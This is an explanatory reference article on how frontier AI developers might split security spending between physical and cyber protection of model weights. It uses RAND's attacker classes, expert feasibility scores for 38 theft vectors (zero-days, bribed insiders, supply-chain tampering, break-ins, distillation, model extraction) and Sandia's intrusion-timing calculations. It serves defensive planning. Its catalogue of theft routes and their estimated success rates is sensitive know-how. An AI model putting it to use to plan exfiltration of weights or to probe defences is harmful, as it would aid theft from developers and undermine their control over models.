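# How to divide security spending between physical and cyber protection of frontier AI model weights

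## What is being protected, from whom, and what counts as physical or cyber spending

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts until the model works. A leading model has billions of them, stored in ordinary files that take up terabytes. Someone can copy these files over a network or carry them out of a building on a drive, and an employee authorized to open them can pass them on. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day (OpenAI and Anthropic among them), have to prevent all of this on a limited budget. They spend part of it on physical protection, such as guards and locks, and part on cyber protection, such as software that controls and records who reads the files.

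Much of the public work on the problem starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US non-profit research organisation. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and the scale it built from those interviews is still the usual way to describe how well a developer protects its models.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids most of the cost of developing it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By RAND's estimate, running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that rate, a thief would have to generate around 15 trillion tokens to spend as much as GPT-4's training cost. These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long since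 surpassed the ones they describe. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), a Greek outlet's summary of a Financial Times report, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights themselves.

Theft also ends the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts whose users had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer cannot ban users of a copy running on somebody else's machines. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor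 at New York University, told CBS News that a model's safeguards become "effectively meaningless" once people hold its weights. He was talking about open-weight models, which developers publish on purpose, but the same is true of a closed model whose weights have been stolen.

Open-weight models also affect how much a theft would matter. RAND sets aside any model whose weights are already public, because nothing remains to steal, and lists the availability of comparable capabilities elsewhere as a factor in choosing a level of protection. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some closed frontier models in some categories. If so, stealing one of those closed models gains a thief less than its training cost suggests. This reasoning does not apply to a model well ahead of any open-weight one.

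### Theft, sabotage and the loss of a site

Theft means copying the weights. The developer still has its model, may not notice the theft, and cannot recall the copy. Sabotage means altering the weights, or the systems around them, so that the model misbehaves or fails. Destruction means losing the machines, for example to a fire or an attack on the power supply. If a data centre burns, a developer with a second copy of the weights elsewhere loses hardware and months of work but keeps the model.

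RAND's report covers only theft, including the copying of a model's behaviour by training another model to mimic it. It describes sabotage and loss of service as important but leaves them for others to study. The distinction affects spending because measures against destruction can make theft easier. Spare copies in other places protect against destruction, but each one gives a thief another target, so RAND urges developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely watched systems. Other measures, such as blast walls, protect against destruction but do nothing to prevent copying. Much of a data centre's perimeter spending protects very expensive chips, and the owner would need most of it even if no weights were on site.

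### Where the copies are

RAND distinguishes five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own internal use, the public service through which customers send requests, and installations where another organisation runs the model. Physically, these include large training clusters, more widely spread inference servers (the machines that answer users), cloud partners' data centres, and sometimes colocation sites, where several companies rent space under one roof. Weights also sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, although the speaker expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. RAND would rule out storing weights on local devices from the second of its five security levels.

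A developer can isolate some of these settings more than others. It can disconnect a research store of weights from the internet, at some expense, but not the servers that answer customers, since customers reach them online. In a cloud partner's building or a colocation hall, the cloud partner or colocation operator controls who can get near the racks.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

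RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the attacker definitions unchanged and extends the scheme to the research ideas behind the models. The levels below are for weights.

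| Class | What the attacker has, at most | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill spends several days and $1,000. | SL1 will probably stop amateurs. |
| OC2 | One capable professional spends several weeks and $10,000, using hacking infrastructure of their own. | SL2 will probably stop most opportunistic professionals. |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals spend several months and $1 million, or an insider abuses the access they already have. | SL3 will probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. |
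| OC4 | A hundred specialists spend a year and $10 million with a state's resources behind them. | SL4 will probably stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public spend years and $1 billion. | SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. |

RAND says the first four security levels would likely stop the attackers they are designed for, but claims only that SL5 plausibly would, and it thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to set out what an SL5 data centre would require. The budgets understate what states can do, because a state agency reuses tools it has already paid for, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than a hundred OC4 operations a year.

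The step from OC3 to OC4 deserves the most attention when deciding how to divide spending. RAND describes outside attackers up to OC3 as information-security people, and adds professionals in physical operations and human intelligence (recruiting and deceiving people) only at OC4. Some OC3 groups could certainly break into a building, and RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations among them. Still, a developer aiming for SL3 is planning mostly against hackers and its own staff, while one aiming for SL4 also has to plan for government-backed break-ins.

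### Whether anyone has done it

By RAND's count, the weights of a model then at or near the frontier have leaked for good at least once, and perhaps twice. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A more recent case concerns Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered a break-in by a financially motivated criminal group on 6 October 2026. On 24 October intruders reached its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* adds that the attackers had used an employee's credentials and had compromised some customers' model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup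 Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg, mentions access to partly built models. None of these accounts names the models or describes anyone entering a building. Because Fireworks runs open models, much of what it hosts was probably public already, and the private part would be customers' own adaptations. The attackers very likely obtained somebody's weights, but nothing published suggests that they were frontier weights.

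In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report describes weak security and does not allege a theft.

Neither the Fireworks break-ins nor the Financial Times report amounts to a confirmed theft of frontier weights, but a theft could have gone undetected or unreported. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public, and most intruders of that class stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. Copying the weights also leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing. The lack of a known theft is therefore decent evidence that no one has stolen and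 published the weights, but little evidence that no state agency has secretly copied them.

### Sorting the measures

Physical measures control who can stand next to the machines: guards, barriers, visitor logs, locked racks, and searches for intruders or planted devices. Cyber measures control what people and programs can do through the machines' connections. They include encryption, access control, monitoring, and egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected system in a given time and so exploit the sheer size of the files. Personnel measures concern the people whom a developer has already let in, through vetting, insider-threat programmes, and rules that two people must approve a sensitive action. (RAND files that last rule under access control, where software enforces it.)

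A fourth group of measures protects against both physical and cyber attacks. From SL3 upward, RAND calls for hired testers to test physical security as well as the network. An incident response team has to deal with missing drives as well as stolen passwords. Confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted even while working on it, should hinder both malicious software and someone with physical access to the server.

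Physical and cyber spending overlap. A guard who finds a doctored USB cable, such as the $180 one RAND mentions that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, is doing physical work to prevent a network intrusion. If that made the guard a cyber expense, almost any item could be put in almost any category. It is more workable to sort spending by what the money buys, so that guards count as physical whatever they stop, and to list shared items separately.

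The number of physical and cyber measures does not show how much each kind costs. RAND's overview of SL3 adds about forty measures to those of the lower levels, and only three of them concern guarding premises. But one of those three, guarding or locking a data centre at all times, may well cost more than a dozen of the software measures combined.

### What the accounts leave out

A developer that rents its computing pays for guards as part of the rent. The only physical entry in RAND's SL1 benchmark is the data centres of cloud providers, so at that level a company gets its physical security by being a customer. As an invented example, two developers might each receive $12 million worth of cyber protection and $4 million worth of guarding a year. One owns its site and records both amounts, so physical security is a quarter of its total. The other rents, so its security budget shows no physical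 spending, even though it has bought the same protection. The landlord's accounts would not show how much was spent on guarding the renter's weights, because the same guards also protect the hardware and the other tenants.

Lost research time is even harder to find because it doesn't appear in any security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that strong measures constrain collaboration and slow development, noticeably at the third level and severely at the fourth and fifth. They are discussing the protection of research ideas, which they expect to cause more friction than protecting weights, but RAND also warns that SL4 for weights requires sacrificing significantly more productivity than lower levels do. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, says developers still need to isolate systems and further limit employees' access, among other steps, according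 to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Both measures are cheap to buy, but they slow researchers' daily work.

RAND's experts disagreed most about how much cyber protection disrupts work. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to, for example, the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Some thought egress limits were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and seriously obstructed legitimate work. A comparison of cyber and physical budgets that ignores lost time will therefore understate the cost of cyber protection by a disputed amount.

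### Remote threats and local ones

Developers usually divide the money on the assumption that the risk of remote attack is constant and the same for every site, while physical risk varies. An attacker abroad can probe a server in Texas as easily as one in Finland, at any hour, and a flaw in shared software exposes every site that runs it. Physical risk depends on the address, the landlord, the neighboring tenants and the country. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. On this view, a developer can settle most of its cyber protection once for all copies but has to settle physical protection building by building.

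This planning rule seems sound, with some qualifications. Sites that face the same remote threat may have different defences, and a forgotten copy on a weaker system undoes the protection of the others. Insiders and suppliers don't fit neatly into either the physical or the cyber half of spending. The rule also doesn't specify how large either half should be, and RAND states explicitly that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another. RAND's experts varied relatively little in their estimates of how feasible purely digital attacks are, but a great deal in their estimates for physical intrusion, supply-chain compromise and the recruitment of staff. Developers therefore have much firmer expert opinion on the remote threat than on the chance of a break-in.

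## Which routes to theft are remote, which are physical and which are both

An owner can list the ways its weights could be stolen before spending anything to protect them. The list starts with each place that holds a copy and the people, machines and suppliers that can reach it. The owner then writes out complete routes, from the attacker's first foothold to getting away with a usable copy, and notes whether each step can be taken remotely or needs someone at the site or someone who already has authorised access. RAND puts a security plan built on this kind of threat model first among its urgent recommendations. In 2024 it judged that frontier developers had not yet fully adopted any of those recommendations.

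### RAND's list as a starting point

RAND's report lists 38 "attack vectors" in nine categories. A vector is one means of getting closer to the weights, such as a stolen password or a bribed employee, and a route usually combines several. The researchers collected candidates from published work and expert interviews, and kept a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack. They kept a few others on weaker grounds, either because most of the experts who commented thought a new technique was likely to work, or because several experts reported uses that had never become public. The list therefore leans towards methods attackers have already used. RAND does not claim that it is complete, and assumes that states have methods unknown to outside experts.

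Later RAND work builds on the same framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for stealing research ideas, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a building design intended to meet SL5.

RAND does not label its vectors as remote or physical, so the classification in the table below is this reference's own. A vector counts as remote if the attacker needs nobody on site, physical if somebody must be there, and mixed if it usually combines the two. It counts as insider if it works through a person or organisation with authorised access.

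| Category | In plain words | Vectors by kind |
|---|---|---|
| Running Unauthorized Code | Using software flaws to make a machine obey the attacker | 4 remote |
| Compromising Existing Credentials | Obtaining and misusing passwords or keys that belong to staff | 4 remote |
| Undermining the Access Control System Itself | Breaking the encryption or login system | 4 remote |
| Bypassing Primary Security System Altogether | Finding a badly configured system, a forgotten copy or a weaker way in | 3 remote |
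| AI-Specific Attack Vectors | Attacking machine-learning software, or copying a model through its answers | 5 remote |
| Nontrivial Access to Data or Networks | Reaching disconnected networks, reading signals that equipment gives off, tapping lines | 3 mixed |
| Unauthorized Physical Access to Systems | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover | 6 physical, 1 mixed |
| Supply Chain Attacks | Going through the products, code or firms that the developer relies on | 1 remote, 1 mixed, 1 insider |
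| Human Intelligence | Bribing, blackmailing or planting staff, or gaining a hold over the organisation | 5 insider |
| **All 38** | | **21 remote, 6 physical, 5 mixed, 6 insider** |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A planted device is mixed because somebody has to bring it in, but the attacker can then usually operate it remotely. In the supply chain, tampered code is remote, tampered equipment is mixed, and a vendor that holds the developer's information counts as an insider, although a thief could hack the vendor instead of corrupting its staff. A forgotten copy counts as remote, but a burglar could steal it if it is on a laptop. Reclassifying three or four such cases would leave remote vectors at about half the list, still by far the largest group.

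### How the experts estimated feasibility

RAND estimated how likely each of its five attacker classes would be to succeed with each vector, on a scale of 1 to 5. Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The researchers first asked experts for estimates, then invited them to correct provisional scores, and finally held workshops to debate the scores. They describe the result as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. They disregarded any claim that known attacks contradicted.

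Three vectors of different kinds show how the estimates vary. The remote one is exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Vector | Kind | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Remote | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | Physical | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
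| Bribes and cooperation | Insider | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |

Attackers' budgets probably explain part of the jump in the first row. RAND reports market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. An OC2 attacker's whole budget is $10,000, while an OC3 group can spend $1 million.

Each percentage is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection, the lowest level. An operation counts as a success if it brings the attacker a useful step closer to the weights, even if several steps remain, so the percentages are not the chance of losing the weights. On most rows, an operation should be less likely to succeed against a developer near SL3, and an attacker who makes many attempts is more likely to succeed than the table shows. The scores are therefore most useful for seeing where an owner stands before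 it has bought much protection.

The experts also scored some vectors on the assumption that a particular defence was in place. They gave an OC3 attacker at most a 20 percent chance of evading a physical access control system, against 40 to 60 percent for direct physical access in general. The tasks differ somewhat, but the gap is a rough indication of how much a working barrier reduces criminals' chances. It helps much less against the strongest states, whose chance of evading such a system the experts put above 80 percent. That is higher than their figure for the same attackers getting direct physical access. Perhaps the experts took direct access to mean reaching the machines, since the two figures otherwise make little sense together. Either way, a one-point difference is too small to rely on.

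Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so a given score may rest on a few opinions. RAND asked them to concentrate on the estimates they thought were wrong, which may have corrected the worst errors but makes it hard to tell how much support the rest had. The experts also agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about OC1 to OC3, and their views on physical intrusion, suppliers and recruitment varied widely. The estimates for a state agency breaking into a building or bribing a technician are therefore among the least reliable in the table.

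RAND also describes the scores inconsistently. A note to the table gives the chance for an arbitrary member of the class, while the accompanying explanation refers to whichever member is best at that attack. The difference matters most for OC3, which includes both hacking gangs and disgruntled employees. An employee may already have access that a gang would have to buy, but lack the gang's tools. If the scores describe the best member each time, the OC3 column combines strengths that no single real attacker has.

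### Why the number of vectors is not a budget

The fact that 21 of the 38 vectors are remote doesn't justify giving cyber protection 55 percent of the money, because the count depends heavily on how finely RAND divided them. RAND splits software flaws into four vectors, according to whether a fix exists and how many unknown flaws the attacker can draw on. It treats an armed break-in as one vector, though a specialist in guarding buildings could easily have split it into four. RAND says it grouped its vectors into categories mainly for readability.

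A thief needs only one complete route, so strong defenses against remote attacks do not protect the weights if a contractor can walk out with a copy on a drive. But one vector may be useless without another. RAND describes how attackers broke into LastPass, a password storage company. They exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix came out. They then recorded the employee's typing and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. This route combined at least two vectors from different categories, and either updating the software or requiring more than a password to log in might have stopped it.

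Security engineers often draw such routes as an attack tree, with the loss at the top and the ways of causing it branching out below. Some branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough. Others are steps that the attacker must all complete. If the chances are independent, the attacker completes a route with a probability equal to the product of its steps. The chance that at least one route succeeds is

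$$P(\text{theft}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n),$$

where each $p$ is the chance that one route succeeds.

An invented example shows what follows for spending. Suppose an attacker tries three routes:

- On the remote route, the attacker steals a login (50 percent), reaches the system that holds the weights (40 percent) and sends the files out over the network (50 percent). Together that makes 10 percent.
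- On the insider route, the attacker recruits somebody with access (20 percent), who sends the files out over the network (50 percent). That is also 10 percent.
- On the physical route, the attacker gets into the building (10 percent) and leaves with a drive that yields readable weights (20 percent), which makes 2 percent.

The chance that at least one route succeeds is about 21 percent. Halving the chance of a stolen login lowers it to 16 percent, and guards who stop every break-in lower it to 19 percent. An egress limit that cuts the chance that a thief can send the files out from 50 to 10 percent lowers it to about 6 percent, because the remote and insider routes both depend on that step.

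Before the limit is in place, guards who stop all break-ins remove less than a tenth of the total risk. Once it is in place, the three routes are equally likely, and the same guards remove about a third of the remaining risk. The value of a physical measure therefore depends on how much the owner has already done about the other routes, which a count of vectors doesn't show.

The assumption of independence does not hold for real attackers. An attacker who fails on the network learns from the attempt and may target a person next, and an insider can make a break-in much easier. The 10 percent figure for the egress limit is also too optimistic if the RAND experts who think such limits do little are right. The example shows why a step that several routes share usually deserves attention before a step that only one of them needs, but not how much to spend.

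### Steps that several routes share

An attacker may have dozens of ways in, but most remote routes, and many insider ones, end with terabytes of files crossing the same few network connections. RAND recommends limiting the bandwidth between the machines that hold weights and the outside world, physically as well as in software. At SL4 it no longer trusts software assurances at critical points, because it thinks an attacker with many zero-days can defeat them. RAND's data-centre design goes further and uses data diodes, which pass data in one direction only, so a link that carries data in cannot carry weights out.

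The number of copies also affects both remote and physical routes. Keeping weights on a few central systems removes forgotten copies, which RAND's experts thought an OC4 attacker would have more than an 80 percent chance of exploiting. It also leaves a thief less to gain from devices in other locations, where the same attacker has a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting physical access. Centralisation would probably be counted as cyber spending, but it weakens a physical route too. RAND adds that many other controls depend on it. For instance, a company cannot monitor copies it does not know about.

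Authorising fewer people leaves fewer targets for bribery and blackmail, and fewer logins for a remote attacker to steal. RAND says that reducing the risk from employees also reduces the risk from outsiders who impersonate them. People disagree about whether restricting access slows research too much, but the effect depends on what the excluded people lose. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in AI labs does not require direct read access to the weights of the full frontier model. If so, a developer can let researchers use the model through a narrow software interface that answers their requests without giving them the files. The interface would protect against both a dishonest researcher and a hacker who had taken over an honest researcher's account.

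Some routes avoid these steps. The network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, so encryption and device control still matter. Distillation, in which someone trains another model to mimic the original from its answers, needs no access to the files. Neither does model extraction, which works out parts of a model by sending it many queries. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model this way, and OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled one of its models. RAND's experts rated both routes low in 2024, at no more than 40 percent for OC4. Distillation yields an imitation rather than the original weights, though that may be enough for a thief.

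Relying on a shared step also creates a single point of failure. If the egress limit is the only barrier on three routes, a single misconfiguration reopens all three. RAND addresses this by requiring two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It probably makes sense to block the shared step first, then add a second, independent barrier to each route that depends on it.

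### Suppliers and insiders

Supply-chain attacks exploit a developer's trust in products and firms it does not control. When criminals stole customer data from the US retailer Target, they first broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to Target's network. RAND evidently had such cases in mind when it wrote that SL3 should cover the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. For every class of attacker, its experts gave the same scores to using an individual zero-day, tampering with an organisation's equipment and services, and tampering with code that the organisation builds into its own software. By these scores, a developer that pays for constant software updates but never checks its suppliers leaves open a route about as easy as the one it closed.

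Insider routes are harder to classify as remote or physical, because an insider may use digital or physical means. The experts widely agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and RAND notes that the danger spans many of its categories, well beyond the five vectors under Human Intelligence. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks remaining at that level.

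An employee's rank is a poor guide to the insider risk they pose. Experts told RAND that even well-protected systems may give a few people in operations or legal departments emergency access to everything, including the encryption keys. RAND's researchers were particularly worried about these accounts because they bypass most other defences and some of the people who hold them know little about technology. An owner that lists only its AI researchers as potential insiders will miss these people.

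After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the US National Security Agency's secrets in 2013, the agency "had to recognize that trusted insiders could pose real threats", Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers. It began to monitor staff for unusual behaviour and to require two authorised people to approve risky actions. Software can do much of the monitoring and enforce the two-person rule, so defending against insiders does not always mean spending on vetting or guards. RAND's two critical measures against insiders at SL3 are a shorter access list and a hardened interface to the weights.

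### How the mix changes with the attacker

The table combines RAND's scores with the sorting above to count the vectors of each kind that each attacker could use with some confidence. It includes only vectors that the experts gave at least a 60 percent chance of success.

| Kind | All vectors | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 21 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Mixed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
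| Physical | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Insider | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 38 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

All the vectors an opportunistic professional can use with confidence are remote. For criminal groups and insiders, about seven in ten of the likely vectors are remote, and for the strongest states, about half are. The combined count of the other three kinds grows most between OC4 and OC5, rising by eight while the remote count rises by three. These totals are uncertain because the scores behind them are, but the trend would hold even if the scores contained considerable error.

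Few of the vectors that only states can manage are remote. RAND says that eight vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although its scores give nine. The extra one is probably military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. Of the nine, four are physical, two involve insiders (one is planting an agent as a job candidate), one is mixed (reading information from a machine's emissions or other side effects) and two are remote. RAND suggests that many companies may have overlooked these vectors, since nobody needs to defend against them until a state becomes interested.

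A state that can use physical means may not prefer them. AI Frontiers describes how a top agency might run several efforts at once, with hackers probing the network while others recruit staff, tamper with hardware on its way to the site and study the building's power use. It would break into the facility only if all else failed. This is consistent with RAND's expert scores, which assume an attacker willing to use a vector when the theft requires it. A high score for a break-in therefore means that it would probably work, but indicates little about how often anyone would try it. Closing the quieter routes makes a break-in attempt more likely. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which addresses the highest security level, Nevo calls for work on hardware, personnel and facilities alongside software, and argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against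 the most capable states.

The mix also depends on what the owner is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated human routes to research ideas as highly feasible for every attacker class, including amateurs, because an idea can leak in a conversation. For weights, the 2024 experts gave amateurs no more than a 20 percent chance on any of the human-intelligence vectors. Weights are terabytes of numbers, too much to pass on in conversation, so an insider who wants to steal them has to move files, which the owner can monitor.

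RAND's 2024 scores for remote attacks by the least capable attackers, OC1 and OC2, are probably now too low. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, and all seven are remote: social engineering (tricking staff into helping), password guessing and the five AI-specific vectors. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations. It concludes that capabilities have outgrown the simpler test settings and that future tests probably need defenders who fight back. Nobody yet knows how far off the remote scores are for a network that somebody is actively watching. The physical scores for the same attackers should have changed much less, because an AI agent does not get a novice past a guard.

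## How to assess the physical risk of each site

A site risk analysis estimates who might attack a site, how they would do it and how well current security measures would stop them. A developer needs one for every site that holds a usable copy of its weights, because physical risk, unlike most remote risk, depends on location.

Two US government bodies have already worked out most of the method. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons and the protection of nuclear material, teaches engineers to calculate whether guards would reach an intruder in time. *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter and Rodriguez, 2007), written for a training course on nuclear facilities, explains the calculation. The Interagency Security Committee's *The Risk Management Process* (2024) covers the related decisions, including how much protection a building needs and who has to sign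 when it gets less. The committee's standards cover US buildings, including leased ones, that federal employees occupy for nonmilitary work, according to CISA's *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers*. The standards don't bind AI developers, but developers can copy the process.

### Describe the site

The assessor first records what an intruder would find, because a server with readable weights in its memory, a drive of encrypted weights, and an office where staff can only send requests to a model need very different protection. The assessor should also record where the encryption keys are, who holds a badge, who owns the building, who else rents space in it, and how far away the guards and police are.

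The Interagency Security Committee gives each building 1 to 4 points on each of five factors: the importance of its mission, its symbolic value, the number of people in it, its floor area and the threat to its occupants. A total of 5 to 7 points puts the building at Level I, and 18 to 20 at Level IV. The occupants may then raise or lower the level by one to account for something these factors miss.

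Data centres would score low on this scale. An unmarked building of 200,000 square feet with 60 staff, no visitors, no history of trouble and little crime nearby would get 3 points for size and 1 for each of the other factors except mission. Even with the full 4 points for mission, its total of 10 would put it in Level II, the same band as many ordinary offices. The people and size factors mostly reflect how much damage a terrorist could do and have little to do with theft.

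The committee lets agencies place one-of-a-kind buildings at Level V even when their scores are low. Its example is a small, obscure laboratory whose scores greatly understate the importance of its work on disease agents. A developer should make the same exception for any site with readable frontier weights.

### State the attacker

A design basis threat describes in writing the attackers a site must withstand, including their number, skills, tools and inside help. The committee keeps one for federal buildings, and every federal assessment must consider all the events in it. That document and the matching list of countermeasures are for official use only, so a private developer has to write its own.

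RAND's attacker classes are a reasonable start, but guards can't plan around a figure like a $10 million budget, so the developer has to describe who the attackers might be and what they would do. For a site that should withstand OC3, the description might be four burglars with power tools and a van who have paid a cleaner for the alarm schedule. For OC4, it might be two specialists who can pass as maintenance contractors and open commercial locks without leaving marks, and who want to leave a device behind without taking anything.

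Matter and Rodriguez include an insider in every design basis threat and have the analyst consider two cases. An insider who helps outsiders makes the sensors, barriers and guards less effective. An insider acting alone may bypass several of them, so the analyst works through that case separately, on worksheets.

It is safer to assume the same minimum attacker capability at every site with a readable copy of the weights than to assume a weaker attacker at quiet sites. The copies are interchangeable, so a thief who can choose will go to the easiest site. The assessment should then add threats specific to each location, such as a hostile neighbour or a government that might send its own people in. The committee's process matches protection to the risk at each address, which makes sense when each building holds something different.

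### Trace the ways in

Sandia's tool for this step is the adversary sequence diagram. The analyst draws the site as a series of nested areas, from the public road to the target, with a layer of protection between each area and the next. For a data centre, the areas might be the grounds, the building, the data hall, the locked cage, the rack and the drive. Each layer consists of things an intruder could get through, such as a door, a wall, a duct or a loading bay. An intruder's path passes through one of these at each layer.

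Some paths skip a layer, and the analyst has to draw these shortcuts too. For example, if the cage shares a wall with the corridor, an intruder can cut through that wall without entering the data hall. The intruder may also use force, stealth or deceit at each step, so a typical site has hundreds of possible paths. Theft adds more because the thief also has to get out, and ten ways in and ten ways out make a hundred combinations.

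Unlike nuclear material, weights can leave a site over a cable. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes four modes of attack: purely physical, purely cyber, cyber attacks that a physical step makes possible, and physical attacks that a cyber step makes possible. Planting a device so that a colleague abroad can read the files is an example of the third, and hacking the badge system so that a burglar can walk in is an example of the fourth. The diagram therefore needs to show network connections as exits, and the people who run the network have to help draw it.

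This also affects when the guards must arrive. Sandia's stricter goal is to stop the intruder before they move the material. For weights, a better goal is to stop the intruder before they touch the machine, because a hidden device can keep working long after the intruder leaves.

### Estimate detection, delay and response

Sandia's measure of how well a site resists an attacker along one path is

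$$P_E = P_I \times P_N.$$

The probability of interruption, $P_I$, is the chance that enough guards arrive before the intruder finishes to force the intruder to stop and deal with them. The probability of neutralisation, $P_N$, is the chance that those guards then end the attack, for example by capturing the intruder or driving them off.

Detection counts only if it comes early enough. An alarm helps if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to respond, and the response time includes sending the alarm, checking that it is real and getting people to the spot. The last sensor that meets this condition is the critical detection point. $P_I$ is the chance that at least one sensor up to that point notices the intruder:

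$$P_I = 1 - (1 - d_1)(1 - d_2)\cdots(1 - d_k),$$

where each $d$ is the chance that one of those sensors works, and the sensors work independently.

At a hypothetical site, guards take 8 minutes to respond to an alarm and neutralise 80 percent of the intruders they interrupt. A fence sensor detects 90 percent of intruders, who then need 10 more minutes to complete the theft. A door sensor detects 95 percent, but by then they need only 6 more minutes. The door alarm comes too late, so only the fence sensor counts, and effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

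Adding a barrier behind the door that takes 3 minutes to break through leaves 9 minutes after the door sensor detects an intruder, so both sensors count toward $P_I$. The chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so $P_I$ is 0.995 and effectiveness rises to about 0.80. The table compares this with other changes to the original site.

| Change | Sensors that count | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
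| None | Fence | 0.72 |
| Door sensor improved from 95 to 99 percent | Fence | 0.72 |
| 3-minute barrier between fence and door | Fence | 0.72 |
| 3-minute barrier behind the door | Fence and door | 0.80 |
| Response cut from 8 minutes to 5 | Fence and door | 0.80 |
| Fence sensor improved from 90 to 99 percent | Fence | 0.79 |
| Neutralisation improved from 80 to 90 percent | Fence | 0.81 |

Two of the purchases have no effect by this measure, including a barrier identical to the one that works. The other four give nearly the same result, so the owner can choose among them mostly on cost. No sensor or barrier can raise this site above 0.80, because the guards lose one encounter in five.

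The delay depends partly on how the weights are stored. A thief who has to copy two terabytes at two gigabytes a second needs about 17 minutes at the machine, which gives guards that much longer to respond if a sensor has already raised the alarm. A thief who pulls out a drive that already holds readable files needs almost no time there. Encrypting the drive, which would normally come out of the cyber budget, can therefore add more delay than another door would.

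A risk assessment has to use values measured at the site. Sandia's software includes typical values for sensors and barriers, but Matter and Rodriguez insist that these don't give accurate results. Assessors can time the guards' response in drills and have testers try to get through the doors. Neutralisation is harder to measure. The options run from expert opinion through computer simulation to mock attacks with real people, and the more accurate methods generally cost more.

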